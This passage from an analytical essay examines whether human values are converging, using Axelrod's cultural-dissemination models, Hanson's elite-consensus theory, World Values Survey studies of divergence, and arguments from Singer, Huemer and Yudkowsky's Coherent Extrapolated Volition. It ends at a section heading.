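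Contact over longer distances made convergence easier. Averaged over the nine combinations in the table, maps where each village had four neighbours ended with 3.4 regions, and maps where each had twelve ended with 1.5. As the map grew, the number of final regions first rose and then fell. With five features and fifteen traits, it peaked at about 23 on a grid of 12 by 12, then fell to about six on a grid of 50 by 50 and two on a grid of 100 by 100. Axelrod suspected a programming error, but colleagues who rebuilt the model in other software got the same result. Large maps take much longer to settle, and in the meantime traits keep circulating, some of which give villages on opposite sides of a border something in common. In one of the largest runs, a single culture ended up covering 9,999 of the 10,000 villages.

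In the only relevant field study Axelrod could find, larger islands had more languages. Solomon Islands smaller than 100 square miles had one language each, and larger ones had about one more for every additional 190 square miles. This is evidence against the near-uniformity that the model might suggest for a worldwide process. The model leaves out two likely reasons for the pattern. Languages drift apart on large islands, and large islands have more varied environments.

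A culture can also win in this model without being better than the others. Suppose six villages stand in a row. Four speak one dialect, and two speak another that differs in a single feature. Whenever the two villages at the border interact, the border is equally likely to move one village in either direction. This continues until one dialect is gone. The larger dialect survives with probability 4/6, because the border starts closer to the smaller dialect's end of the row. Nobody compared the dialects or gained anything by conforming. If the world's values converged in this way, the agreement would be peaceful, but it would not be evidence that the values were right.

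Axelrod thought modern communication could remove distance as an obstacle to contact. When he and his colleagues let every village in their model interact with every other, the differences that local contact had sustained could not last. He added that people who can choose their contacts tend to choose people like themselves. Each group might then become more uniform and more separate from the others, because differences of opinion would limit contact between groups as distance does on the model's grid.

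One reviewer of Axelrod's paper complained that nobody in the model makes choices or tries to influence anyone, so that "politics are absent". Axelrod deliberately left out schools, censors and armies because he wanted to know what copying does without a central authority. A more serious problem for applying the model to real societies is that a border becomes permanent only when the two sides have nothing in common. Neighbouring peoples almost always share something, and a few will talk to each other even if they share nothing.

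### What random change does

People also make mistakes, invent things and meet strangers. Axelrod called such random changes "cultural drift" and considered them perhaps the most interesting extension of his model, and the hardest to analyse. In *Global culture*, Klemm, Eguíluz and colleagues let the model run until it froze, replaced one trait at one site with a random one, let the model settle again, and repeated this many times. The population ended up with one culture. A random change sometimes gives two sites on opposite sides of a frozen border a trait in common. Copying can then start again, and the largest region usually grows as a result.

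If random changes keep arriving while copying continues, the outcome depends on how often they arrive. Let r be the probability of a random change at each step, and N the number of sites. Klemm and colleagues estimated that a uniform population takes about N ln N steps to either drop a change or adopt it everywhere. When r is much smaller than 1/(N ln N), the population has time to do this before the next change, and one culture prevails. When r is much larger, changes accumulate and the population stays diverse.

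The threshold falls quickly as the population grows. With 200 sites, about the number of countries in the world, N ln N is roughly 1,060, so about one random change per thousand steps is enough to maintain diversity. With eight billion sites, one for each person, N ln N is about 180 billion, and almost any rate of change would be enough. This applies an abstract model far beyond its original setting, but it suggests why a few hundred governments might settle on common practices more easily than billions of people settle on common values.

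Klemm and colleagues found that even after one culture prevails, the population moves over long periods from one uniform culture to another. If a singleton were based on common values, its goals would change each time, with no procedure for deciding on the change.

In these models each site copies one neighbour at a time, but people often respond to several others at once. *Local Convergence and Global Diversity* (2011) reports that diversity becomes much more robust when a model allows for this. Someone who picks up a foreign custom may drop it because everyone nearby still follows the old one. *Another phase transition in the Axelrod model* (2016) notes that influence from several neighbours can preserve diversity where one-to-one copying with random changes would lead either to a single culture or to no stable cultures. Cultural differences may therefore last because groups discourage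 their members from experimenting. If so, closed and conformist societies would be the main obstacle to convergence.

### What mass media do

Shibanai and colleagues concluded in 2001, from a version of Axelrod's model, that mass media would create cultural differences in the long run, even when everybody receives the same message. González-Avella, Cosenza and colleagues tested this over a wider range of conditions in *Information Feedback and Mass Media Effects in Cultural Dynamics* (2007). They gave every site an extra neighbour, a media message made up of the most common trait on each feature, and varied how often sites interacted with it instead of with their real neighbours.

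Weak messages reduced the number of cultures in populations that would otherwise have stayed divided, but strong messages split populations that would have become uniform without any media. González-Avella and colleagues explain that sites already resembling the message move closer to it, and so move away from neighbours that do not. Messages based on the most common traits in each neighbourhood produced uniformity more effectively than a single global message.

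*The media effect in Axelrod's model explained* (Peres and Fontanari, 2011) offers a simpler account for a message that never changes. Diversity is higher when sites interact only with the media than when they can also interact with their neighbours, so local contact must make the population more uniform. The message doesn't affect a site that has nothing in common with it. With five features and ten possible traits for each, about 59% of sites would start that way, and they would never change if they interacted only with the media. Contact with neighbours can give them a first trait in common with the message, so a broadcast that takes too much attention away from neighbours ends up influencing fewer sites.

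Research on real audiences also gives reason to doubt that foreign media spread foreign values. Jackson and Medvedev cite evidence that people often prefer national and regional programmes even when their governments do not restrict foreign ones, and they find no clear evidence that watching foreign media leads people to accept foreign values. Researchers who have used media to change norms outside the West have taken care to work with local organizations on local productions. These findings do not confirm the simulations, since people may prefer local programmes simply because they understand the language and jokes.

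### A world elite with shared norms

In these models, convergence is more likely when the population is small and contact does not depend on distance. National elites come closer to meeting these conditions than whole peoples do. Hanson theorises that regulators follow the consensus of a world elite because they fear blame. If he is right, the world would have some common decisions even if ordinary people's values never converged.

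Hanson's most striking example is the worldwide switch to lockdowns and masks against Covid-19. In Overcoming Bias, he points out that governments everywhere refused to try options such as variolation (deliberate infection with a small dose), challenge trials (which infect volunteers to test a vaccine), and cheap, fast tests of lower reliability. If countries were deciding independently, we would expect some to have tried them. He also observes that policy has varied far more over time than between places, as one would expect if elites everywhere take part in the same conversation and sometimes change their minds. Prestigious people have more influence in that conversation, and elites can overrule the usual experts or pick out the few who agree with them.

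He thinks this system is new and probably grew quickly in the decades after the Second World War. In *Staying Like Foragers*, he links it to wealth, health and peace, which he believes have made people more willing to indulge the moral preferences of their forager ancestors. One of these is the view that communities must use norms and governance to stop dangerous competition from undermining their shared values. An elite with that view would probably welcome more global coordination.

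Similar policies are weak evidence of coordination, however. Governments may have chosen lockdowns because they all faced the same virus. A minister who saw another country close its schools could have copied the decision without consulting anyone. Governments could also have taken the same advice, for example from the World Health Organization. The timing of decisions would help to separate these explanations:

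- If the common problem was the cause, each country should have acted when its own infections rose.
- If governments imitated one another, they should have acted soon after neighbouring or prestigious countries did, even where infections were few.
- If they followed common advice, they should have acted after the advice changed.
- If Hanson is right, elite opinion should have changed first, and health authorities should have followed it against their earlier judgement.

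Hanson defends his explanation mainly by arguing that the authorities changed course together without strong new evidence, which is doubtful. By March 2020 the outbreak in northern Italy had overwhelmed hospitals in a rich region, which gave officials elsewhere good reason to reconsider their plans. Policy was also less uniform than Hanson suggests. Sweden kept its schools for younger children open that spring and did not impose a general lockdown, and Britain later ran a challenge trial.

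Another of Hanson's examples looks more like imitation. By his account, the United States began with a property system for the radio spectrum, Herbert Hoover replaced it with government control, and nearly every other country copied the American approach for decades. World-society theory can explain such cases without a worldwide conversation among elites. A regulator may adopt a foreign rule because proper regulators are expected to have it. If this explanation is right, countries with the same rule on paper should often enforce it differently, which the theory calls decoupling. Hanson's theory requires regulators to carry out the consensus in practice, so comparing how strictly countries apply their shared rules would test the two theories better than comparing the rules themselves.

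If Hanson is right about the cause, an elite consensus may work well as a world policy where a country gains little by deviating, or where a technology needs a market larger than one country can offer. It is much less suited to secret weapons programmes, where a country might gain a great deal and nobody would know whom to blame.

It also falls short of Axelrod's criteria for a new political actor, which are effective control over the members (little rebellion and no independent foreign policies), collective action (including a joint foreign policy), and recognition by others as an actor. The thirteen American colonies met these criteria once they had a central government that controlled some important resources and barred the states from making treaties with other nations. The world elite has no comparable power over states. Sweden, for example, did not need anyone's permission to follow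 its own policy in 2020.

Axelrod used a separate model, based on threats, to study how political actors form. Ten actors sit in a circle, and each year three of them, chosen at random, may demand tribute from a neighbour, who must pay or fight. Actors become more committed to each other when one pays the other or when they fight on the same side, and less committed when they fight on opposite sides. In one run, the ten had divided by year 50 into a cluster of six and a cluster of four, with no commitments between the two. Axelrod built extortion into the model because he thought it had been central to the history of state formation, so the result does not rule out union by consent. But his model of culture contains no way for a political actor to form, so even when all 100 villages end up with the same culture, they cannot make a decision together.

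## What four decades of values surveys show

Nearly all the direct evidence on premise 1, that values are converging or will converge, comes from the World Values Survey, whose interviewers have asked people around the world many of the same questions since 1981. This evidence counts against a general convergence. National averages on moral questions such as divorce and homosexuality moved apart between the 1980s and the 2000s and have not clearly converged since.

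### The survey and its questions

The first wave of interviews, from 1981 to 1984, covered 24 countries. The project's founders wanted to know whether economic conditions were changing basic attitudes in industrialized countries, and it expanded to the rest of the world only later, according to *Cultures as networks of cultural traits* (2020). *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) reports that the seventh wave ran from 2018 to 2023 and covered 66 countries with 259 core questions. Interviewers question a new representative sample in each wave, usually at least 1,000 adults per country, so researchers can track countries over time but not individuals.

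Values surveys ask respondents, for example, to pick the qualities they think children should learn and to rate on a ten-point scale whether divorce or abortion can be justified. Researchers often condense the answers into two scores, one running from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from a concern with survival to self-expression. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that these two dimensions explain more than 70% of the variation between societies, and that countries' scores on them correlate at 0.92 and 0.95 between successive waves. Countries therefore keep nearly the same positions relative to one another. The gaps between them could still grow, because the correlation would be perfect even if every country's distance from the average doubled.

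Welzel's emancipative values, which favour individual freedom over obedience, overlap with self-expression values. He separates them from secular values, which reject the authority of tradition and religion. Approval of euthanasia correlates with both. Confidence in churches correlates strongly with the secular scale but only weakly with the emancipative one. People in a country could therefore lose their religious faith and still expect children to obey.

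Countries' values differ widely today. On an individualism index that the Institute for Futures Studies built from seventh-wave survey answers, Norway scores 74, Japan 60, China 49 and Pakistan 31. South Korea scores 48, the same as Mexico and South Africa, which are much poorer.

### Measuring the distance between countries

Jackson and Medvedev used the answers of 406,185 people in the 76 countries that took part at least twice between 1981 and 2022. Of the 1,011 questions in the combined data, they chose 40 that concerned values in a broad sense and that interviewers asked in all seven waves. They converted every answer to a scale from 0 to 1 by subtracting the lowest answer and dividing by the range. On a ten-point question, an answer of 4 becomes (4 − 1)/(10 − 1), or 0.33. They then averaged the answers within each country.

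Their first measure, value variation, is the standard deviation of the country averages on one question in one wave. It is zero if every country has the same average. It doesn't change if every country's average rises by the same amount, so it distinguishes value convergence from a shift in values shared by all countries.

Their second measure, value distinctiveness, describes one country across all the questions. For each question, they found the median of the country averages and took the country's distance from it, ignoring the sign. The score is the mean of the 40 distances:

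D = (|n₁ − m₁| + |n₂ − m₂| + … + |n₄₀ − m₄₀|) / 40

Here n is the country's average on a question and m is the median for all countries. In the third wave, for example, the median for the importance of teaching children hard work was 0.55 and Albania's average was 0.57, a distance of 0.02. If distinctiveness rises in most countries, their averages are spreading out around the median.

### Where countries moved apart

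Variation between countries rose on 27 of the 40 questions. From the first wave to the last, it grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% on prostitution, 61% on euthanasia and 42% on the importance of obedience in children. The other three of the seven questions that diverged most were about divorce, suicide and abortion.

All seven are closely tied to emancipative values. Across the 40 questions, the more closely a question was tied to those values, the more countries diverged on it (a correlation of 0.54). For secular values, the correlation was only 0.19 and not statistically significant. So countries moved apart mainly over how far individuals may depart from what the group expects, and less over religion itself.

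On these seven questions, people in Europe, Oceania and the Americas became steadily more permissive, while averages in Asia and Africa hardly changed. Some countries also moved in opposite directions. Between each country's first and latest surveys, the share of respondents who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

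Divergence does not require anyone to move backwards, though. Jackson and Medvedev compare Canada and Hong Kong, where income per person rose from about $25,000 to about $50,000 between 2000 and 2020. Acceptance of homosexuality rose in both places:

| | 2000 | 2020 | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Canada | 0.49 | 0.74 | +0.25 |
| Hong Kong | 0.29 | 0.44 | +0.15 |
| Gap | 0.20 | 0.30 | +0.10 |

The average for Hong Kong and Canada rose from 0.39 to 0.59, a large shift towards tolerance. But Canada moved further, and the gap between them grew by half. Someone who looked only at Hong Kong would correctly see it becoming more like the Canada of 2000, but would miss that Canada had also changed since then.

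The difference between Hong Kong's score and Canada's grew from 0.20 to 0.30. Hong Kong's score was about 59% of Canada's in both years, but the ratio depends on whether the question is scored for approval or disapproval. If we measure disapproval, Hong Kong goes from 1.4 times Canada's level to 2.2 times. The difference is a better measure because it is the same size either way.

Hong Kong and Canada converged on another question. The share of people who named responsibility as an important quality in a child rose from 19% to 52% in Hong Kong and fell from 53% to 47% in Canada. Jackson and Medvedev cite this as part of their evidence that growing wealth affects values differently in different regions. That may well be so, but these opposite movements also narrowed the gap between the two societies from 34 percentage points to 5.

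### A slowdown after the early waves

Variation on the seven questions grew mostly between the first wave and the fifth, which ended in 2009, and then levelled off through the seventh.

The survey also added countries over time, and a more varied sample would look like divergence even if no country had changed. Jackson and Medvedev checked for this by repeating the analysis with the 54 countries that took part in at least three waves, the 32 in at least four and the 18 in at least five. Distinctiveness rose over time in all three groups.

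Their cleanest test compared the same 33 countries in the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. Distinctiveness rose by about 0.01 from the 1990s to the 2000s, then fell by 0.004 from the 2000s to the 2010s, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.167). The test may have included too few countries to detect a change, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 0.01 to a rise of 0.002, so these countries probably did not keep diverging at their earlier pace. The two researchers also fitted several curves to the data and concluded that divergence had slowed gradually rather than stopping at a particular point.

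The overall rise in distinctiveness was also small, at about 0.003 per wave in the full sample, or roughly 0.02 over the whole period on a scale from 0 to 1. The very large percentages come from a few questions about sexuality and the taking of life.

A slowdown could be the first stage of convergence. Suppose two countries go through the same change in attitudes, but one starts a generation later. In this invented example, the figures are the percentage of people who accept divorce:

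| Generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Country that changes first | 10 | 30 | 70 | 90 | 95 |
| Country that changes later | 5 | 10 | 30 | 70 | 90 |
| Gap | 5 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 5 |

The gap between the two countries grows eightfold and then closes, so a survey that covered only the first three generations would show them diverging sharply. Inglehart's account of generational change makes such a delay before convergence plausible. Jackson and Medvedev acknowledge that Saudi Arabia and Qatar, for instance, may not have been rich for long enough to become secular.

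Their data fit this explanation only in part. Hong Kong does seem to be changing later. But if Asia and Africa as a whole were following behind, their averages on the seven questions should have begun to rise within forty years, and they stayed about level. Pakistan has moved the other way, placing more emphasis on obedience. Jackson and Medvedev's other explanation is that growing wealth and influence lead some countries to affirm their own traditions, as Arab countries may have done with Islam after colonial rule. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to follow successive generations in newly rich countries outside the West. If the delay explanation is right, young adults there should already be giving noticeably more permissive answers than their grandparents.

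### Wealth, distance and religion

Jackson and Medvedev also asked which countries resemble each other. They placed each country on a two-dimensional map that captured about 81% of the variation in the 40 questions, and measured the distance between every pair. They then estimated how well similarity in wealth, in location and in religion each predicted similarity in values, controlling for the other two and for income inequality and political rights. The coefficients are standardized, so their sizes can be compared.

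| Wave | Countries | Similar wealth | Geographic proximity | Similar religion |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 11 | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 48 | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 37 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 52 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 54 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| 7 | 52 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

Wealth was the strongest predictor in every wave, as Inglehart would expect. Geography's coefficient rose the most, from 0.16 to 0.35. The 0.16 is uncertain because it comes from only 11 countries, with a confidence interval of −0.09 to 0.40, but the rise doesn't depend on it. In the third wave, which had 48 countries, the coefficient was 0.13, with an interval of 0.07 to 0.19, far below the seventh wave's 0.30 to 0.40.

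They conclude from this that values converged within regions while diverging between them, which fits Huntington's theory of civilizations. The coefficients alone do not establish convergence within regions. If France and Belgium stayed two points apart for forty years while the distance from each of them to Pakistan grew from ten points to twenty, location would predict similarity much better than before, even though France and Belgium had come no closer to each other.

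More direct evidence comes from smaller groups of countries. Researchers have found convergence among members of the European Union, for example. Bonikowski (2010), in *Cross-national interaction and cultural similarity*, followed 19 national populations over ten years and found that countries that interacted more became more alike. Across a wider area, the same process can produce division. Akaliyski and Welzel (2020), in *Clashing Values*, found that a new cultural divide opened in Europe after communism collapsed, and that it was clearest in emancipative values.

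Wealth might explain divergence as well as similarity. Richer countries had more distinctive values, and the trend over time was no longer significant once Jackson and Medvedev controlled for income and four other national characteristics. They suggest that growing wealth may have driven the divergence by making Western countries more emancipative without having the same effect on most others. But they measured income in current dollars, which makes it rise with inflation as well as prosperity, so it partly tracks the passage of time. Controlling for it could therefore hide a trend that wealth did not cause. Wealth was also associated with distinctive values in Europe but showed no significant relationship with them in Asia or Africa.

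### Studies that found convergence

The best evidence for partial convergence comes from Kaasa and Minkov (2020), in *Are the World's National Cultures Becoming More Similar?* They chose 18 countries to represent the world's cultural differences in a balanced way, and compared the survey's results for 1995–1998 with those for 2010–2014. The countries were the same in both periods, so changes in the sample could not produce the result. There was a common shift towards traits typical of rich, individualist Western countries. The distances between countries changed in three ways:

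- They shrank for the qualities that parents want in their children, as people everywhere moved away from religion and obedience and towards independence and responsibility.
- They grew for moral questions such as homosexuality, abortion, divorce and suicide, even though acceptance was rising.
- They stayed about the same for the importance of religion, work, family, friends and leisure.

The second finding is consistent with Jackson and Medvedev's results. The first seems to conflict with their 42% rise in variation on obedience, but both may be correct because the studies compared different things. Kaasa and Minkov looked at the desired qualities as a group, in fewer countries, and started in the mid-1990s, after part of the divergence had already happened. Together, the results suggest that whether "values" are converging is too broad a question, since the answer can depend on which survey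 questions are included.

Longer records also show a common shift. *Global Increases in Individualism* (Santos, Varnum and Grossmann, 2017) examined 51 years of data on practices and values in 78 countries and found that individualism had risen in most of them, although cultural differences remained sizable. Gert Jan Hofstede's *Cultures change. So what?* reports that a study comparing people by year of birth in over 100 countries also found individualism rising across the twentieth century. Inglehart himself described economic development as pushing societies along parallel paths, which need not bring them closer together, so he did not expect a single world culture in the foreseeable future.

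#### Graduates and the West

Cindel White and Michael Muthukrishna used World Values Survey answers from nearly 270,000 people in 95 countries to compare people within each country by education. York University's *Globally, higher education linked to 'WEIRD' cultural values, York-led study finds* (2026) reports that in 70% of the countries, highly educated people were significantly closer to American values than people with little education were. Russians with little schooling, for example, were very distant from Americans, while Russians with a degree were much closer. The "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) values in question include individualism, personal freedom, trust in strangers and a weaker urge to conform, so the likeness is to Western countries generally, not only to the United States.

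Income and social status showed no such pattern. LSE's *Higher education linked to Western cultural values worldwide* (2026) adds that education did not bring people closer to China, Russia or India. Muthukrishna's explanation is that school systems around the world still reflect their Western origins. If so, the similarity comes from copying rather than from societies reaching the same values separately. Another possibility is that education helps people reason, and that reasoning favours these values. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

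Comparing graduates with other people at one time does not show that the world will converge as more people go to university. Suppose everyone in a Western country scores 70 on a scale of individualism, while in another country graduates score 50 and everyone else scores 30. If the share of graduates in the second country rises from 10% to 40%, its average rises from 32 to 38. The gap narrows from 38 points to 32 if nothing else changes, but if the Western country meanwhile moves to 80, the gap widens to 42.

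New graduates also might not come to resemble existing ones. Students from urban or already individualist families may be more likely to go to university, in which case sending everyone else would change values less than the comparison suggests. A natural experiment could help test this. Norway once raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, so children born only days apart received different amounts of schooling while growing up in the same economy.

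Past trends provide a rough check on the forecast. Since the survey began, education levels in developing countries have moved closer to those in the West, but national values have diverged. Either education has less effect than the comparison suggests, or something else outweighed it.

The finding may matter more to the convergence route for what it suggests about officials than for what it predicts about the public. The people who staff ministries, courts and regulators are mostly highly educated. If their values differ less across countries than those of their fellow citizens do, a worldwide elite consensus of the kind Hanson describes becomes more plausible. White warns against overstating this, since highly educated people around the world still differ a good deal. A graduate elite that agrees with foreign graduates may also disagree with its own voters for that reason.

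### Modernization as water on a seed

The psychologist Thomas Talhelm thinks we should often expect modernization to make cultures diverge. He rejects the view that it weakens whatever tradition it meets. Talhelm (2026), in *Is modernization widening cultural differences?*, proposes that it sometimes acts like water on a seed, making existing differences in belief or custom grow. Wealth and technology give people more choices, and they choose according to the values they already have. The historian Fernand Braudel argued similarly in 1969 that poverty had kept medieval civilizations alike by leaving them few possibilities.

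Talhelm's evidence for a worldwide trend is Jackson and Medvedev's study, so it does not independently confirm that study's findings. He writes that variation across all 40 questions rose by 28%, but that number may come from the study's median correlation of 0.28 between time and variation. A correlation measures how consistently variation rose from wave to wave, not how much it rose.

Talhelm presents new data from China. Growing rice in paddies required villagers to share irrigation and exchange labour, and he argued in earlier work that this made the rice-growing regions more collectivist than the wheat-growing ones. To follow the difference over time, he combined census figures on divorce, people living alone and three-generation households into an index of collectivism for each province. The correlation between rice farming and collectivism rose from 0.18 in 1982, which was not statistically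 significant, to a significant 0.38 by 2020.

Comparing two regions of one country helps rule out other explanations. Talhelm points out in *Why globalization might be pushing cultures farther apart*, his summary for general readers, that new rivalries between world powers cannot easily explain the change, because both regions have the same national government. Unequal growth cannot easily explain it either. The two regions had similar incomes in 1982, and the rice provinces then grew slightly faster. If growth made people individualist, the rice provinces should have caught up with the wheat provinces in individualism.

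The change in the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Mainland China has only 31 provinces and equivalent regions, so a correlation of 0.38 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.65, which easily includes 0.18. Finding that one correlation is significant and the other is not doesn't show that they differ. A proper test would account for the same provinces appearing in both years, and Talhelm's main text does not report one. The correlation could also have strengthened without the gap widening if the index now measures collectivism more accurately, for instance because divorce and living alone are no longer rare.

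Talhelm expects the seed model to apply mainly to attitudes and values, and less to behaviour that depends on money, such as living alone. Yet his Chinese index is made up of that kind of behaviour. Perhaps this makes the result more impressive, since a difference grew where he would least expect it, but the census figures don't directly test the part of the theory about values.

Talhelm acknowledges that the model needs to predict in advance when differences will grow and when they will shrink. He suggests several other causes of growing differences, including migration to places where people feel they fit in, governments that gain support by stressing what divides groups, and a psychological need to feel distinct. If that need proved strong, it would be a serious obstacle to the convergence route, because becoming more alike would give people a reason to differentiate themselves.

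### What national averages hide

Two countries can have the same average even if one is much more divided. If half of a country's people think abortion is always justifiable and half think it never is, their average is 0.5, the same as in a country where everyone is undecided. South Africa and India look fairly close to the world's median, but Jackson and Medvedev note that their citizens disagree with one another a great deal. Countries whose citizens agree more tend to be further from everyone else, including Sweden and Norway on one side and China and Ghana on another. Disagreement rose within some countries and fell within others, with no general trend.

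Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2023), in *Endogenous Partitions*, analysed about 200 questions from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart in 81 countries. They measured the expected distance between the values of two randomly chosen people in a country, then calculated how much it falls when both people come from the same group. On average, it fell by about 3% when people were grouped by ethnicity, about 13% when they were grouped by religion, and about 42% when they were sorted into two groups by their values. Most disagreement in a country therefore lies within ethnic and religious groups. Even if all national averages became identical, people in each country would still disagree with each other much as they do now.

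In the United States, the division between the two values-based groups has been stable since the 1980s. But the share of disagreement that falls between supporters of different parties rose from under 5% before 2000 to about 15%, because the parties came to line up with the existing groups. A conflict over values can therefore become more organized even if the values themselves don't change. Something similar could happen between countries if alliances came to follow long-standing differences in values.

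The questionnaire also has faults. An Institute for Social Research item, *Inglehart cited in story on perceived translational issues in World Values Survey*, summarizes one critic's argument that some apparent changes arose because altered translations led people to understand a question differently between waves. That could well explain a sudden jump in one country, but it is a poor explanation for answers to several related questions moving the same way across whole continents. More generally, the 40 questions had to be in use from the start, when the survey was meant to study change in industrialized countries. Questions designed to detect how rich societies were changing may exaggerate how far those societies have moved away from the rest.

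Jackson and Medvedev therefore call for replication with other data, but there has been little so far. Kaasa and Minkov used the same survey, as did White and Muthukrishna, so any fault in it could affect them all. The set of countries surveyed also changes from wave to wave. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026), which compares language models' picture of cultural change with the survey's, could follow only 40 countries through at least three of the last four waves, and 14 through all four. These analyses end with the seventh wave, and much of its fieldwork took place before the Covid-19 pandemic and the Russian invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

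### Premise 1 on this evidence

Premise 1 has been false in the recent past for the moral values on which people's answers changed most, and roughly half right about what parents want for their children. Whether it will hold in the future remains open, and its defenders can revise it in three ways.

Proponents of the convergence route can say that the rest of the world is following the West after a delay. Divergence in values has levelled off since the late 2000s, which is compatible with this, but it has not yet fallen, and the delay in Asia and Africa would have to be long. They can instead settle for convergence within regions, which has better support but would suit a world of several blocs better than a singleton. Or they can rely on educated elites rather than whole populations, since elites may already be closer to one another in their values. The route would then depend on whether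 those elites could commit their countries to a common authority that most citizens still did not want.

The surveys are less relevant to premise 2. Countries could keep diverging in their views on divorce and still agree on weapons inspections, and the 40 questions were not designed to test whether they would.

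## Whether moral reasoning leads people to the same values

Surveys record the values people hold now, and most people have spent little time examining theirs. Values might still converge if people everywhere corrected their mistakes and thought harder about what matters. Convergence through reasoning would suit this route better than convergence through copying, because people would have their own reasons for keeping the values they reached.

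### The case for agreement through reasoning

Some moral disputes are really about facts, as when two people disagree about legalizing euthanasia because they expect different consequences. Others come from reasoning errors that people admit once someone points them out. Forethought grants that if such mistakes cause enough of our moral disagreements, it would not be surprising if people who made fewer of them came to hold much the same values.

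The philosopher Peter Singer argued in *The Expanding Circle* (1981) that reasoning also changes whom people care about. In his account, humans first cared about their relatives and their own small group. But people who have to defend a decision to the rest of the group can't just say that it benefits them, because that gives nobody else a reason to accept it. They have to offer a reason that others can share, such as that everyone who did the same work should get the same portion. Someone can then ask why the rule should apply only within the group. Singer compared reasoning to an escalator, which can carry people further than they meant to go. He thought it led to equal consideration for the interests of all humans and of other animals that can suffer.

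Becoming more impartial would be the most useful kind of moral change for convergence, because it changes agent-relative goals. A woman who wants her own country to prosper may end up wanting countries in general to prosper if she comes to see nothing special about her country except that it is hers.

Consistency alone does not take anyone that far, because it requires people to treat like cases alike but leaves them to decide which cases are alike. Suppose a nineteenth-century man thought that taxpayers deserved a vote, and a neighbour pointed out that women paid taxes too. He could consistently support women's suffrage, or he could just as consistently decide that what mattered was fighting for the country, as some opponents of women's suffrage argued. Singer therefore also needs the premise that no morally important difference separates insiders from outsiders, and people who value loyalty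 to their own nation deny that premise.

In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016), Michael Huemer argues that people have in fact been discovering premises of this kind. He is a moral realist, meaning he thinks some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes about them. His evidence is the long spread of liberal values, by which he means treating persons as moral equals, respecting individual dignity and opposing gratuitous violence and coercion. He cites a fall in Europe's murder rate from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. He also notes that every country has outlawed slavery, and that about half of all countries were democracies by the time he wrote, up from none by modern standards in 1800.

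Huemer argues that these changes were not random drift because they fit together as parts of one moral outlook, went in the same direction for centuries, and affected nearly every society. They were also too fast for biological evolution, since no gene for racism disappeared when the United States ended legal segregation in the 1960s. He compares them with the history of science. Early societies disagreed wildly about how the Earth was formed, but astronomers in Japan, Egypt, France and Venezuela now agree. He thinks people similarly converged on liberalism because it is correct.

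In the process Huemer describes, reformers only have to be slightly less biased than their neighbours, and no one has to see the whole moral truth. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but not atheism, because he thought an atheist's promises were worthless. Once people had accepted Locke's position, later reformers could argue for extending toleration further. Huemer thinks reformers tend to win because they reason better than their opponents and more often hold influential positions, as writers, professors or political leaders.

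Huemer's argument is weaker if the trends were not independent. Countries copied and pressured one another, as when Britain pushed others to abolish slavery, and campaigners for one cause borrowed arguments from another. Economic change may also have affected several issues at once. People had condemned slavery long before it was abolished, and one explanation for the delay is that employers first needed wage labour as a workable alternative. A moral realist can accept this and say that economic change removed an obstacle to seeing the moral truth, but then that truth explains less of the timing. Attitudes have also converged less than laws. Countries' attitudes to homosexuality and divorce moved apart during the decades in which Huemer finds the trend accelerating.

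Forethought offers other explanations for the spread of liberal values. These values may have spread in one large wave that could easily have carried different ones. If the industrial revolution had happened in China, for instance, modern values might be less individualistic. Societies with liberal values may do better economically once they have industrialized, or globalization may reward countries for conforming.

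A singleton could form around false values, so whether liberalism is true doesn't directly matter. But the cause of the trend towards liberal values affects whether it will continue. If people are discovering a truth, we should expect them to keep converging even in very different conditions. If liberal values spread because they suited industrial economies, the trend could stop or reverse when human labour loses its economic value.

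Decolonization, one of the liberal trends on Huemer's list, worked against political unity by increasing the number of independent decision-makers. Huemer counts the collapse of the British and French empires as moral progress, and thinks the British gave up theirs partly because they had a conscience. As more people came to agree that nations should govern themselves, United Nations membership grew from 51 states in 1945 to 193.

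### Ideal reasoners and extrapolated wishes

Humans may be bad at moral philosophy. Bostrom has suggested that our most celebrated philosophers can barely do philosophy, like dogs walking on their hind legs. A superintelligent machine might do much better and settle questions that have divided people for millennia.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) depends on this hope. He suggested that a superintelligence should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had "grown up farther together". He begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. Someone who wants to help Fred, and knows the diamond is really in box B, will not just hand him box A.

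For larger questions, the machine would have to predict what a much better informed Fred would want, which could go wrong in several ways. Yudkowsky uses "spread" for how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wishes are, "muddle" for how far they contradict one another, and "distance" for how hard they would be to explain to the person as he is now. The machine would act only where many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree, without strong opposition. A clear, strong preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%, so this is not a majority vote. Preventing something would take less agreement than steering humanity towards a particular future. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should fail visibly and safely.

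The proposal therefore needs some convergence, but much less than complete agreement. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes a machine that finds that nearly everyone would object to being turned into paperclips, but that people differ in their tastes in pizza toppings. The machine should prevent the first and not interfere with the second. People might also accept the procedure before they know its results, much as two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron can agree on an experiment to measure it.

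This would not be an example of the convergence route even if it worked, because a machine able to carry out humanity's extrapolated wishes everywhere would already be a singleton. The agreement would only supply its goals. The people who agree are also hypothetical, but premise 4 requires the consent of actual people, who might refuse what their better informed selves would choose. Yudkowsky himself thinks that someone helping a friend should not go beyond what the friend would readily accept, although he thinks different precautions apply to machines.

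### Objections to convergence by reflection

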